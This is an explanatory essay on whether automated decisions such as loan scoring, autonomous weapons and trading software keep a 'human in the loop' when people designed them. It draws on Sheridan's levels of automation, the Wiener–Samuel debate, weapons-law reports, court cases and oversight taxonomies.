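# Whether an automated decision can lack a human in the loop when humans designed the system

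## Automated decisions and the idea of a loop

An automated decision is an outcome that a computer system produces for a particular case by applying criteria to data. Banks use such systems to approve or refuse loans, welfare agencies to flag suspicious claims, and employers to sort job applications. The criteria may be rules that somebody wrote, or a model that a computer fitted to past cases, together with a threshold, the score at which the outcome changes. The *Automation* chapter (2003) of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard defines automation as the independent accomplishment, by a device or system, of a function that a human used to carry out. "Independent" here means independent of the person who used to do the job. The definition does not cover how far the system is independent of the people who built it.

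People who worry about automated decisions often ask for a "human in the loop", and they usually mean that somebody should take part before the outcome takes effect. One reply is that the request is redundant, because humans designed the system in the first place. In steps, the argument runs:

1. People design every automated decision system.
2. Whoever designs the criteria decides the cases to which those criteria apply.
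3. So a person decides every case, and a human is always in the loop.

The first premise is less contested than the second. *Trustworthy human-centric based Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2024) notes that people build these systems and make decisions at many moments in their development and use, sometimes for settings the designers never had in mind. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) expected people working with computers to set the goals and "determine the criteria". The second premise starts from a similar idea and adds that determining the criteria amounts to deciding each case. Most of the disagreement is about that addition, and about what "decides" and "in the loop" mean in it.

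### A bank with 10,000 applications

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 loan applications and uses a model to estimate the probability that each applicant will fail to repay. The bank's software refuses applicants whose estimated risk is above 10% and approves the rest, except that it sends the 1,000 applications between 9% and 11% to a loan officer, who reads each file and decides. The bank sends the other 9,000 applicants a decision letter without any employee having looked at their files.

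People made at least six choices before any of this could happen.

- They chose the data, meaning the past loans from which the model learns. The bank knows who repaid only among people it lent to, so the applicants it once turned away are missing from the record unless somebody finds a way to represent them.
- They chose the target, or objective, which is the quantity the model learns to predict. "Default" could mean 90 days late within two years, or never repaying the full sum, and the two definitions may rank some applicants differently.
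- They chose the features. The model may use income, existing debt and years in the present job, for instance, but not the applicant's postcode.
- They chose the threshold. Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank €1,000 and a default costs it €9,000. Lending then breaks even at the risk *p* for which (1 − *p*) × 1,000 = *p* × 9,000, so *p* = 10%. A bank that minded more about turning away people who would have repaid would put the line higher.
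- They chose the routing: 1,000 files for the officer and not 100 or 5,000, with closeness to the threshold as the ground for selecting them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends going by the stakes, with a person approving each decision above a certain value or for a vulnerable group.
- They chose deployment. Somebody in management put the system into use, for these loans and from this date, and could have declined to.

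All six choices belong to design time, when people build and configure the system. At run time, when the system produces outcomes, the officer is the only person who handles applications. The six choices may also come from different organisations. A software company (the provider) may pick the data, the target and the features, and the bank that uses the product under its own authority (the deployer) may set the threshold and the routing.

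The list does not show how much each feature counts towards the score. A training procedure computes those weights from the data, and nobody at either firm picked them one by one.

### Causing, deciding, answering

Suppose the software refuses an applicant with a predicted risk of 30%. We can ask whether a human caused the refusal, whether a human decided this case, and whether a human can answer for it. The argument above treats these as one question, but they can have different answers.

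People helped cause the refusal, since without them there would be no model, threshold or letter. It is harder to tell whose choice made the difference. If the bank's risk committee had set the threshold at 15%, the applicant at 30% would still have been refused, while an applicant at 14% would have received a loan. A different target or different features might have changed the 30%, but nobody can know that without refitting the model. A person can also cause a refusal without deciding anything, as when a clerk mistypes an applicant's income.

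A committee that sets a threshold for approving applications makes a general decision, because it chooses a rule for all of them before it knows of any. An officer who approves or rejects a single application makes an individual decision. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (2024) assigns the two to different people, a "strategic decision-maker" who settles values and long-term aims and a "practical decision-maker", such as a caseworker, who oversees individual decisions. The caseworker may then face a tension between the two kinds of decision that nobody in that position can resolve. For example, a loan officer may have instructions to keep defaults down and a sympathetic application to decide. Those who say that design is enough to put a human in the loop think the general decision already contains the individual ones. Their critics think that something remains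 to be decided, or at least that nobody has decided it yet.

Answering for a refusal means owing the applicant an explanation, and perhaps a remedy, or deserving the blame. This is different from causing or deciding the refusal. A branch director may have to answer for a refusal that she neither caused nor decided, because it happened in her branch. An officer who approved a loan because of a well-forged payslip decided the case but may deserve no blame for the loss. Some philosophers hold that learning systems can create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody meets the conditions of blame for a harm.

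### Where the loop comes from

The loop is a concept from control engineering. In a heating system, a sensor measures the room's temperature, a controller compares the reading with the setting, and an actuator (the valve on the boiler) turns the heat up or down. The room warms or cools, the sensor takes a new reading, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call the loop closed because each action affects what the sensor measures next.

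A person can serve as the controller, as when a pilot reads the instruments, moves the stick and reads the instruments again. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, divides the history of the field into three fifteen-year phases between 1940 and 1985. In the second, researchers adapted systems engineering models to describe the entire closed loop, including the human operator. The operator is literally a human in the loop, and without the operator the loop is open.

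This arrangement worked poorly over long distances. An operator on Earth steering a vehicle on the Moon sees the result of each movement only after signals have travelled both ways, so the operator has to move it a little, wait, and move it again. Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* describes "supervisory control" as a way around the delay. Instead of steering, the operator gives a goal to a computer at the remote site, which works towards it using its own sensors and actuators. The name comes from an analogy with a boss directing and monitoring a subordinate.

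*Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) describes two loops. The computer closes a low-level loop with the machine, and the human closes a high-level loop through the computer. The human's work has six parts: planning, teaching (giving the computer its commands), monitoring the automatic execution, noticing when it fails or finishes, intervening, and learning from experience.

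In the late 1970s, T. L. Brooks worked on a robot arm at MIT that could take a nut off a bolt. The operator taught the arm a short program to grip the nut, give it half a turn and pull. If the arm met more than a certain force, the nut was still on the thread and the arm gave it another turn; otherwise, the nut was free. The operator set that force beforehand and took no part in the individual tests, but could press a stop button or take over with the control stick at any moment.

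The operator of the arm and the bank's risk committee both set a number in advance and let a machine apply it. But the operator watches the arm and can reprogram it immediately, while the committee sees no individual applications and may wait years to find out who defaulted.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) think that a drawing by Sheridan may be one of the earliest to show such a loop, though they doubt that the metaphor suits systems like the bank's at all. They also distinguish a control loop, in which somebody acts on feedback, from an information loop. A colleague who asks to be "kept in the loop" is asking for an information loop, and wants to hear the news, normally without having to act on it.

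### Levels of automation

There are many arrangements between a person doing everything and a computer doing everything. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) put them on a scale of ten levels in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) restates the scale in roughly the form below. The right-hand column, which is not in the paper, connects the levels to the idea of a loop.

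| Level | What the computer does | Can the outcome take effect without a person? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does all the work | No |
| 2 | Lists all the options | No |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Yes, unless the person stops it |
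| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Yes |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Yes |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it | Yes |
| 10 | Acts without regard to the person | Yes |

Parasuraman and colleagues also split the work into four functions, each of which can be automated to a different level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. At the bank these are fetching the credit records, computing the risk, choosing between approval and refusal, and sending the letter. The bank has no single level of automation, because the level varies by application and by function. For 9,000 applications, all four functions are at the top of the scale. For the 1,000 that the officer decides, the software still fetches the records and computes the risk, but the choice is at level 4 if the screen suggests an outcome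 and lower if it shows only the file.

They warn in their paper that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. For example, the officer used to read every file, including the easy ones, and now reads only the borderline ones.

The levels describe who does what while a system is handling a case, so they don't include a person who set the threshold last year. In Sheridan's account, however, the supervisor's first tasks are planning and teaching, which both happen before the machine runs. Engineering usage therefore gives some support to each side of the dispute over the loop, which may be part of why the dispute persists.

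### In, on and out of the loop

The three everyday terms are a coarser version of the scale. A human is in the loop, in the narrow sense, if the individual decision cannot take effect without that person's contribution (levels 1 to 5). A human is on the loop if the decision takes effect by default but the person can stop or change it (level 6). *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of these roles, turns this distinction into an exact causal test. A human is out of the loop if nobody contributes to the individual decision or can stop it before it takes effect (levels 7 to 10), even if somebody hears about it afterwards.

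By these definitions, the loan officer is in the loop for 1,000 applications, and every human is out of the loop for the other 9,000. If the bank advertised "a human in the loop", the claim would be true of one application in ten. If the bank held each automatic refusal for a day so that a duty manager could review the refusals and stop any of them, the manager would be on the loop for those refusals.

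Some definitions are less strict. Wilson and colleagues cite a typical one that requires only that human input remain in the process "at some level", and they find it too vague to be useful. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds another position, "over the loop", for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance. According to the same work, this kind of oversight handles large numbers of cases well but detects harm to an individual late. The risk committee would be over the loop, and on the narrow definition it is not in the loop at all. A wider sense counts choices made before a system starts running, such as those in planning and deployment, as human control of what follows. The argument that a human is always in the loop needs something like this wider sense.

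In machine learning, "human in the loop" also describes people who help train a model by labelling examples or correcting its answers. Wilson and colleagues accept that this is a real loop, since the model improves, people respond to the new version, and it improves again. But nobody designed this training loop as a form of oversight. A clerk who spent last spring marking old loans as "repaid" or "defaulted" was a human in the loop in this sense, but had no part in handling any of the 10,000 applications.

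## The case that a human is always in the loop

People who hold that a human is always in the loop think an automated decision is like a standing order for rent, on a larger scale. Somebody settles the outcome in advance, and a machine carries it out later. A tenant who sets up a standing order decides once, and the bank then pays the landlord on the first of every month. The tenant, rather than the bank's computer, decided to pay the rent in March, perhaps two years earlier, and may have been asleep when the money left the account.

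Applied to the bank with 10,000 loan applications, the argument runs as follows:

1. A program assigns an outcome to every application it could receive. The bank's software refuses any applicant whose estimated risk is above 10%.
2. By adopting the program, the bank adopts all of these outcomes, including the refusal of anyone whose risk comes out at 30%.
3. When such an applicant turns up, the software finds that the rule applies and carries it out. No further choice remains.
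4. A choice made in advance is still a choice, as with the standing order.
5. So people at the bank chose to refuse this applicant.

This argument is stronger than the claim that humans designed the system, because it depends on somebody adopting the program. For example, a firm that writes loan software but never sells it does not refuse anyone a loan.

A supporter can also imagine that the bank hires a clerk to compare each score with 10% and stamp the file, and forbids the clerk to look at anything else. The clerk is a human in the loop in the narrow sense, since no letter goes out without the stamp, but contributes nothing to the choice. If the refusal is a human decision when the clerk does the comparing, it is hard to see why it would not be one when software does it.

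The analogy with the standing order is weakest on what each party knew. The tenant knew the amount, the date and the landlord, whereas the risk committee knew nothing about this applicant and may have had little idea what sort of person would score 30%. Even if the criteria fix every outcome, which is a separate question, it is unclear whether the committee chose outcomes it could not foresee.

### Lovelace, Wiener and Samuel

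The view is older than the electronic computer. In 1842 L. F. Menabrea published an account in French of the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose calculating machine that Charles Babbage had designed but not built. Ada Lovelace added her own commentary to an English version in *Notes by the Translator* (1843). In Note G, which *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints in full, she warned against exaggerated ideas of the machine's powers. She wrote that the engine has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

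Lovelace's claim is about where the results come from, not whether people know them beforehand. People can still learn from a machine that originates nothing, because it can give them results they didn't already have. In the passage that Libarynth's *the analytical engine* quotes, Lovelace also expected the machine to have an "indirect and reciprocal influence" on science, because arranging formulas to suit it would show them in a new light.

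Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), thought that the public had drawn a much larger conclusion from this sort of idea. People assumed that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put in, and inferred that a machine of human making must always remain open to human interference. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, which appeared in the journal *Science* that May, rejected the assumption entirely. His argument has five steps:

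1. Some machines revise their own way of working. A learning checkers program gives numerical weights to factors such as pieces lost and mobility. From time to time it stops playing and works out which weights would best have separated the games it won from the games it lost.
2. After 10 to 20 hours of this, such a program can beat the person who wrote it, with tactics and weights that nobody foresaw.
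3. People may be able to understand any machine sooner or later, but possibly not until long after it has finished its task.
4. To prevent a disaster, people need to know in time that one is coming. A working off switch is not enough.
5. So a machine can escape the effective control of its makers even though they could, in principle, stop it.

Wiener illustrated the fourth step with a patient who has locomotor ataxia. The patient may have good muscles and still be unable to stand, because he cannot sense his body's position. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory that somebody has programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt from a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

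Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Samuel Quotes* reproduces the main sentences of his reply. Samuel started from the premise that a machine has no will. Any intentions it seems to show are either ones the programmer specified in advance or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer also specified. A machine does nothing until somebody has instructed it how to proceed, so, malfunctions aside, nothing comes out of it that was not put in. He thought anyone who denies this must believe either that magic exists or that human will is an illusion too.

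Samuel's argument depends largely on the word "derived". People chose the aim of the checkers program, the factors it could consider and the method for adjusting the weights, but nobody chose the weights themselves. Samuel still attributes the weights to the programmer, though indirectly, and by that standard even a move that astonishes the programmer is attributable to the programmer.

Samuel and Wiener are partly addressing different questions. Samuel denies that a machine has purposes of its own, but the bottle factory has none either. Its owner asked for as many bottles as possible and got them. Everything in Samuel's reply could be true and the owner could still lose the factory. Samuel makes a good case that people cause what their machines do, but Wiener argues convincingly that they may still be unable to stop it. Whether the owner *decided* to fill a warehouse with unsaleable bottles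 remains open, though he certainly decided on the policy that filled it. Samuel was not persuaded, and in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a later set of comments on another of Wiener's papers, he still complained of Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation".

### Weapons and the wider loop

The US Department of Defense counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) quote this definition in *Out of the Loop* and add that even a fully autonomous system is "never entirely human-free", because somebody has to program it to work within certain parameters and somebody has to decide to use it on a particular battlefield. They were both at the US Naval War College at the time and were responding to Human Rights Watch, which wanted a ban on such weapons partly because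 it saw no fair way to hold anyone responsible for what they do.

Schmitt and Thurnher argue that someone who programs a weapon to commit war crimes is accountable for them. So is an operator who sends a weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants into a place where the two mix, and so is a commander who knew about the attack and let it go ahead. But they think it "spurious" to suggest that designers might be accountable for a war crime unless they designed the system specifically to commit one. This is a difficulty for the view that design alone puts a human in the loop. If designing a system made its outcomes the designers' own decisions, designers ought to be the first people to answer for them. In Schmitt and Thurnher's version of the case for a human in the loop, designers are nearly the last, and responsibility rests mostly on the choice to launch.

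The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, went further in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). It argued that there are no fully autonomous systems, just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers, because human operators supervise every system at some level and designers build limits into its software. The Board also wanted the Defense Department to stop relying on numbered levels of automation, like those of Sheridan and Verplank, and to ask instead which tasks and responsibilities fall to people and which to the computer. The comparison with soldiers can also support the other side, because an army gives soldiers orders and limits too but still regards a soldier who shoots as having decided to do so.

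The fullest account of the wider loop is *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), which the Advisory Council on International Affairs and a committee of international lawyers wrote for the Dutch government. The report uses "narrow loop" for the process in which a weapon selects and engages a specific target. The wider loop is the whole targeting process, in which people set objectives, choose targets and weapons, consider the danger to civilians and decide whether to deploy. The report's example is the Harpy, an Israeli drone that flies a search pattern over a chosen area and attacks enemy radar installations that match its programmed criteria. The operators know the type of target, the area and the length of the mission, but they don't know which radar installation the drone will hit. Humans are therefore outside the narrow loop but still play a crucial part in the wider one.

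The Dutch bodies were somewhat uneasy about the word "decide". They write that a deployed weapon decides which specific target to engage, but a few lines later they write that in reality the weapon "does not make any decisions", because it only acts on human rules and on signals from its sensors.

The Dutch bodies were more definite about responsibility. When a weapon selects its own targets, the definitive decision to use force is made at deployment rather than at firing. Accountability therefore shifts to the commander who deploys the weapon, and possibly to the person who activates it, leaving no gap. The commander has to know how likely the sensors are to misread a signal and whether the software could allow attacks on false targets. A commander who uses the weapon in a type of situation it was not developed for may be reckless, and cannot claim afterwards that the result was unforeseeable.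 The Dutch bodies admit one weakness in this argument. Most scholars think that the statute of the International Criminal Court does not cover recklessness, and if they are right, that court could not punish some reckless deployments, although national legal systems all have a version of the concept.

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (2019), call the wider loop "overly permissive". They accept that if planners already know that a radar station stands on a certain hill, humans have taken the targeting decision at the planning stage, and somebody need only confirm before the strike that nothing relevant has changed. But if a weapon searches for targets of opportunity, nobody has selected the target it finds. If civilians are nearby, the state owes them a duty of care but has no agent who can still influence events. Weapons that loiter for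 long periods make the problem worse, because the conditions that justified the launch may disappear while the weapon is in the air. Amoroso and Tamburrini also cite the International Committee of the Red Cross, which holds that control in the wider loop does not adequately capture what humanitarian law requires.

Both authors belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group that campaigns for limits on such weapons. ICRAC's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* set a much higher standard, under which a commander should have full awareness of the target area when initiating a specific attack. The Dutch bodies had already replied to an earlier statement of this demand, pointing out that people have fought without perfect, real-time knowledge of the target since the invention of the catapult, and that only modern weapons allow anyone to abort an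 attack in flight. This is a fair reply to ICRAC's standard but a weaker one to the point about targets of opportunity, because whoever fired a catapult chose what to aim at, and the stone could not switch to another target after launch.

The Dutch bodies later changed their position, at least in part. In the Advisory Council on International Affairs' *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022), they abandoned the loop terms, on the ground that these had not helped international efforts to clarify concepts and rules, and called for an explicit ban on fully autonomous weapons. They also adopted a five-level scale from Amoroso and Tamburrini, who had adapted it from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the fifth level, a weapon selects and attacks targets based on goals that people defined when planning or activating the mission, with no human involvement after that. The Dutch bodies now hold that there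 is no human control at this level, whereas in 2015 they would have placed the planners in the wider loop.

This is only partly a retraction. The 2022 text classes the Harpy as semi-autonomous because it cannot change its own criteria, and describes such weapons as being under a form of meaningful human control, meaning control sufficient to keep humans responsible. Yet the Harpy picks its radar installation after launch, so it seems to fit the fifth level too. The Dutch bodies also want several people to share control across design, procurement and use, and to exercise it earlier the more autonomous the weapon is. This is still recognisably the wider loop under another name. Their list of people who may have to answer for unlawful attacks now includes developers, most of whom Schmitt and Thurnher would excuse.

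Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, tries to give the advance decision more substance. The proposal is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state what medical treatment they want in case they later become unable to decide. A military could write an "advance control directive" for systems that act too fast for people to follow, too slowly for people to stay alert, or in too many places at once. Before deployment, commanders would study the system in simulations that slow down the fast operations and speed up the slow ones, so that a person can follow and judge each choice. They would then authorise a set of actions, with experts at hand and no time pressure. Devitt's reason is that people cannot speed up careful, reflective reasoning. An officer who thought a situation through a month in advance may well decide better than one who has four seconds to respond.

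The medical analogy partly supports the view, because people already treat a patient's past instruction as a decision about the present. But a doctor at the bedside has to judge whether the patient had this situation in mind, and nobody makes that judgement once the weapon is acting alone. Patients also write directives about their own treatment, whereas a commander would be authorising force against other people. Devitt offers a method but does not settle what legal and ethical limits each directive would need.

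### Courts that looked to the programmer

In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit held an insurer to a decision its computer had made. A driver whose car insurance had lapsed for non-payment had an accident and then paid the premium. State Farm's computer reinstated the policy from a date before the accident, and the company argued that the computer's mistake should not bind it. The court reasoned that a computer operates only on the information and directions of its human programmers, and that "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." It traced the reinstatement to errors and oversights by State Farm's agents and employees.

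The judgment made State Farm answer for an outcome that its people had caused, though none of them had decided to insure an accident that had already happened. It therefore supports a weaker claim than the view it seems to endorse, that a human decides every case.

*Quoine v. B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, was harder because the law required the judges to determine what a person had known. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2 traded on it through a program designed by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. He had included fallback prices for when the program found too few orders to calculate a market price, and one of these was 10 bitcoin for one ether. In April 2017 a fault in Quoine's own systems left the market with very few orders. The platform then began closing the positions of customers who had borrowed to trade, and B2C2's program sold them ether at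 the fallback price, about 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine's defence was mistake. Roughly, a party can escape a contract made by mistake if the other side knew about the mistake and took advantage of it. But software had made the trades on both sides, and no human knew of them as they happened. The majority noted that the programs were deterministic, meaning they always produce the same output from the same input. For such programs, it held, the court should consider what the programmer knew between writing the program and the formation of the contract. The test was whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a trader acting under a mistake would accept this price, and whether he was trying to profit from that. The majority found that he was not. It also thought that the customers had been mistaken about how the platform would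 work, not about the terms of the trades, and that this kind of mistake did not support Quoine's defence. B2C2 therefore won its contract claim.

Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, not what a programmer had been thinking long before them. He was confident that such a trader would have recognised a fundamental error at once. On that test, Quoine could have reversed the trades.

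The majority and Mance disagree about when the human judgment takes place. The majority places it at design time, as in the argument about the bank. Mance treated the trades as events that nobody had yet judged, so he supplied the judgment of an imaginary trader at run time. The majority's test also fits some programs better than others. It fits Boonen's because he chose the figure of 10 bitcoin himself. A loan model with fixed weights is deterministic too, but nobody chose its weights, so asking what its programmer knew about a particular score may produce no answer. The trial judge, Simon Thorley, had expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence.

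### Machines as artefacts

Philosophers who defend the view tend to argue from the nature of machines. In *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006), Deborah Johnson argues that an action in the strict sense comes from an agent's intention to act, and that computers have no such intentions. They have functions, which designers build in and users set in motion. A computer system's behavior therefore involves the intentions of its designer and user as well as its function. Johnson sees computers as components of human moral action rather than neutral tools, so on her account a system's designers and users are still involved when it does harm.

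The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) that people own robots and determine what they do, either directly or by specifying how they acquire their intelligence. Calling a robot responsible for its actions, in her view, misplaces a responsibility that belongs to people. She and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant extended the argument in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017) to proposals for giving robots legal personhood, which owners could use to avoid liability. A bank employee who tells an applicant that the computer rejected the application similarly shifts responsibility to a machine.

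Wiener had used slavery to make a point about control. He wrote that owners want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. A clever Greek slave, he argued, must often have dominated the actions of a less intelligent Roman master. Wiener and Bryson can both be right, because Bryson's point is about responsibility, and a master whose slave runs the household may still have to pay for what the slave breaks.

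Johnson and Bryson make a strong case against blaming the machine, but it does not follow that some person deserves the blame. According to Devitt's summary of the usual conditions, people are morally responsible only for consequences they could reasonably have foreseen, and a careful deployer may not have foreseen what happened. A defender can reply that people choose to use machines whose behaviour they cannot foresee, and can be held responsible for that choice. This is persuasive if they had some warning of what might happen, but less so otherwise.

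### If every system has a human in the loop

The objection to this view is that if designing a system is enough to put a human in the loop, the phrase is true of every system and can't distinguish one from another. Nobody could break a rule requiring a human in the loop. Someone designed the land mine and someone buried it, so a human would be in the loop when a farmer steps on it twenty years later. A human would also be in the loop for all 10,000 loan applications, including the 9,000 that nobody reads as well as the 1,000 that the officer does.

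Defenders can respond by adding conditions. In 2015 the Dutch bodies made an exception for weapons that would put humans "beyond the wider loop" by adapting to their surroundings and attacking targets that nobody had programmed or anticipated. They accepted that a true accountability gap could then emerge, but thought it unlikely that anyone would develop such weapons for decades. Under this test, though, the land mine still has a human in the wider loop if whoever buried it could foresee that somebody would step on it. And if the test depends on what people anticipated, the fact that humans designed a system is not enough to show that a human is in the loop.

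Defenders can also say that the objection mistakes the purpose of the claim, which was to locate responsibility, not to describe how a system operates. This reading fits Schmitt and Thurnher's *Out of the Loop*. They expect the United States to stop keeping a human in the loop for lethal targeting, but they still insist that people are responsible for what the weapons do. These positions are consistent, just as the owner of a parked car that rolls down a hill may have to pay for the damage even though nobody was at the wheel.

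This second reply makes the view non-trivial, but it gives up what most people understand by "a human is always in the loop". An applicant who asks the bank for a human in the loop probably wants somebody to read her file. Telling her that the risk committee is responsible does not address that request, wherever one draws the boundary of the process.

Even as a claim about responsibility, "a human is always in the loop" does not identify who is responsible, which an applicant or a court needs to know. The software company chose the features and the bank chose the threshold, so each can blame the other. The judges and military lawyers got further because they looked beyond the fact that humans had made the machine. They pointed to the errors State Farm's employees had made in handling the policy and to the commander's choice to deploy the weapon. Boonen had designed the program that made the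 trades, but the majority still asked what he had known.

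## The case that someone must take part in each decision

According to the rival view, a human is in the loop only if someone contributes to the individual decision while the system is running. The loan applicant who wants somebody to read her file is asking for this. The people who chose the data, the target and the threshold finished their work before she applied. They helped cause her refusal, and some of them may have to answer for it, but none of them considered whether to lend to her.

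On this view, no human is in the loop when the bank pays the rent in March under the standing order, because nobody takes part in that payment. This is odd, since it is hard to deny that the tenant decided to pay it. Supporters can accept this by saying that "in the loop" describes only who takes part at run time, and that whether somebody decided the outcome beforehand is a separate question. The tenant did decide beforehand, but he knew what he was agreeing to in a way that the risk committee did not.

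### Gates and switches

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Kevin Baum and Johann Laux make this view precise. They count a person as in the loop if the process needs that person's contribution before any output can take effect, and as on the loop if the person can redirect a process that would otherwise run without them.

The test is whether decisions still go out when the person is removed. Without the loan officer, the 1,000 borderline applications sit in a queue and nobody gets a letter, so the officer is a gate. Without the duty manager, the automatic refusals still go out after their one-day hold, so the manager is a switch. On the ten-level scale of automation, the change from gate to switch is just one more step, from approval at level 5 to a veto at level 6. Baum and Laux think it is a difference in kind. Their view is plausible because the process stops if the person falls asleep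 at level 5 but continues if they do so at level 6.

Suppose the manager reads a refusal and deliberately lets it pass. She was a gate if the letter needed her consent. Otherwise, her attention had no effect on this letter, although she would have stopped a bad one. When she reverses a refusal, she is necessary for that outcome but is still a switch in the process as a whole. So if she reverses five refusals in a month, five people get their loans because of a human decision, and she is only on the loop for everyone else.

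### Oversight before, during and after the decision

Baum and Laux also sort switches by when they can act. Oversight is synchronous if a person can intervene before the outcome takes effect, even after some delay, so the manager's one-day hold qualifies. Their example of such a delay is a system that releases decisions only after somebody has reviewed the batch, but that reviewer may not be a switch. The manager is a switch if the letters go out at the end of the day unless she objects. If they wait until she has finished, she seems to be a gate by Baum and Laux's test, even if she releases 800 letters with one click.

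In asynchronous oversight, people review decisions after the system has made them. The risk committee might study last quarter's refusals and then move the threshold or have the model retrained. This can help next quarter's applicants but not anyone the bank has already refused.

Anticipatory oversight means setting limits in advance. A self-driving car brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to step in, but somebody can adjust the brakes' sensitivity beforehand. The bank's committee does something similar when it sets the threshold at 10% or forbids the software to refuse anyone who has been a customer for twenty years.

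Anticipatory oversight comes close to the view that a human is always in the loop, because every designer sets limits in advance. Baum and Laux therefore distinguish oversight from design in a footnote. They count setting limits as oversight if it happens while the provider has the system in service and concerns a specific deployment and, most importantly, if the person can inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits. They count a choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life as design.

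At the bank, setting the threshold and the routing counts as oversight if the committee can review the first month's results and change them. Choosing what the model predicts may not count. If the software company sold the same model to forty banks under contracts that fix it permanently, predicting "90 days late" was a design choice. If the company revises the model for this bank every year, the same choice looks more like oversight. An applicant with a 14% risk would get the same letter whether the bank can change its 10% threshold or the software fixes it permanently.

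Whether people can revise the rule is a good test of institutions, since a bank that can correct its rule is in a better position than one that can't, but it does less for the individual. Baum and Laux accept this when they write that only synchronous oversight can make a person necessary to a particular decision, while the other kinds act on the process. Only synchronous oversight puts a person "on the loop" in the stricter sense that somebody can stop the decision itself. It is also unclear how much "can revise" requires, since a committee that has the power to change the threshold but has not met for three years still seems to qualify.

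### Why have a person consider each case?

One reason to have a person take part in each decision is that they can attend to the particulars of a case. The bank's model uses years in the present job, so an applicant who started a new job last month looks risky. Somebody reading her file would see that she had left a series of temporary contracts for a permanent post at higher pay. The designers could add a feature for this, but they would have to think of it first, and the next unusual applicant will probably differ in some other way. This reason is weaker if the model has already used everything in the file. It also suggests that the bank is sending the officer the wrong files. The bank picks those closest to the threshold, but the unusual files most need a reader, and some of them may have scores far from the threshold, such as 30%.

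Another reason is mercy, which means treating people more leniently than the rule requires because of their situation. The bank could write an exception for the recently bereaved, but an applicant who met that condition would then be entitled to the exception and would not need mercy. Mercy seems to require somebody who has discretion when the case comes up. But discretion also allows favouritism. An officer may be lenient with people who remind him of himself, and an applicant with an equally sad story and a stricter officer can fairly complain. Lending to someone who will default may not be kind either, so mercy is a better argument for a human judge than for a human loan officer.

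People also want someone who can hear an objection. An applicant may say that the debt on her record belongs to another woman with the same name. Whoever listens has to understand a reason that nobody anticipated and have the authority to act on it. An officer who hears appeals against automatic refusals could do this without approving each decision beforehand, as long as the remedy comes in time. It probably does for a credit card, but it may come too late for a house that another buyer wants, and it is always too late for a missile strike.

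All three reasons depend on a person getting something right that the system would get wrong, or at least doing something better. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), gives one that does not. It can be put in four steps:

1. Judges, doctors and citizens have duties towards the people they make decisions about, because of the relationship between them.
2. Some of these decisions, such as a life sentence or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment, go to the core of a person's life.
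3. The person concerned is then owed "recognition respect", which is roughly respect for her standing as a person. Somebody must appreciate what is at stake for her in particular, make the decision and tell her.
4. If an institution hands the decision to a machine, nobody does this, even if the machine reaches the same answer that human experts would have reached.

Susienka thinks the people who hand over such decisions lose something too, because they stop exercising their judgment and taking responsibility for their society. She concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases.

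Susienka agrees with the other side that people program these systems, select the data and choose where to use them, and she stresses this to attack the idea that AI is objective. But she still thinks a human decision is missing. So the two sides can disagree about whether human involvement in the design is enough, even if they agree about everything that happened at that stage.

Her argument is persuasive for a life sentence. Whether it covers a loan is less clear, and she leaves it to public deliberation to decide which cases count. A mortgage might qualify, but a store card presumably would not. The argument is also easiest to accept when the machine and the experts are equally accurate. If doctors wrongly refused treatment more often than the machine did, some patients would reasonably give up the recognition to get the treatment. The argument also depends on the person bearing the weight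 of the decision, which a judge who just reads out a score does not do.

### Where the process begins and ends

The definition requires a contribution to "the process", but people can count different steps as part of a process. An essay in the magazine Providence uses the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set region of the sky, switches on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and calculates how to intercept it. A human is in the loop if the process includes the release, but not if it includes only the steering.

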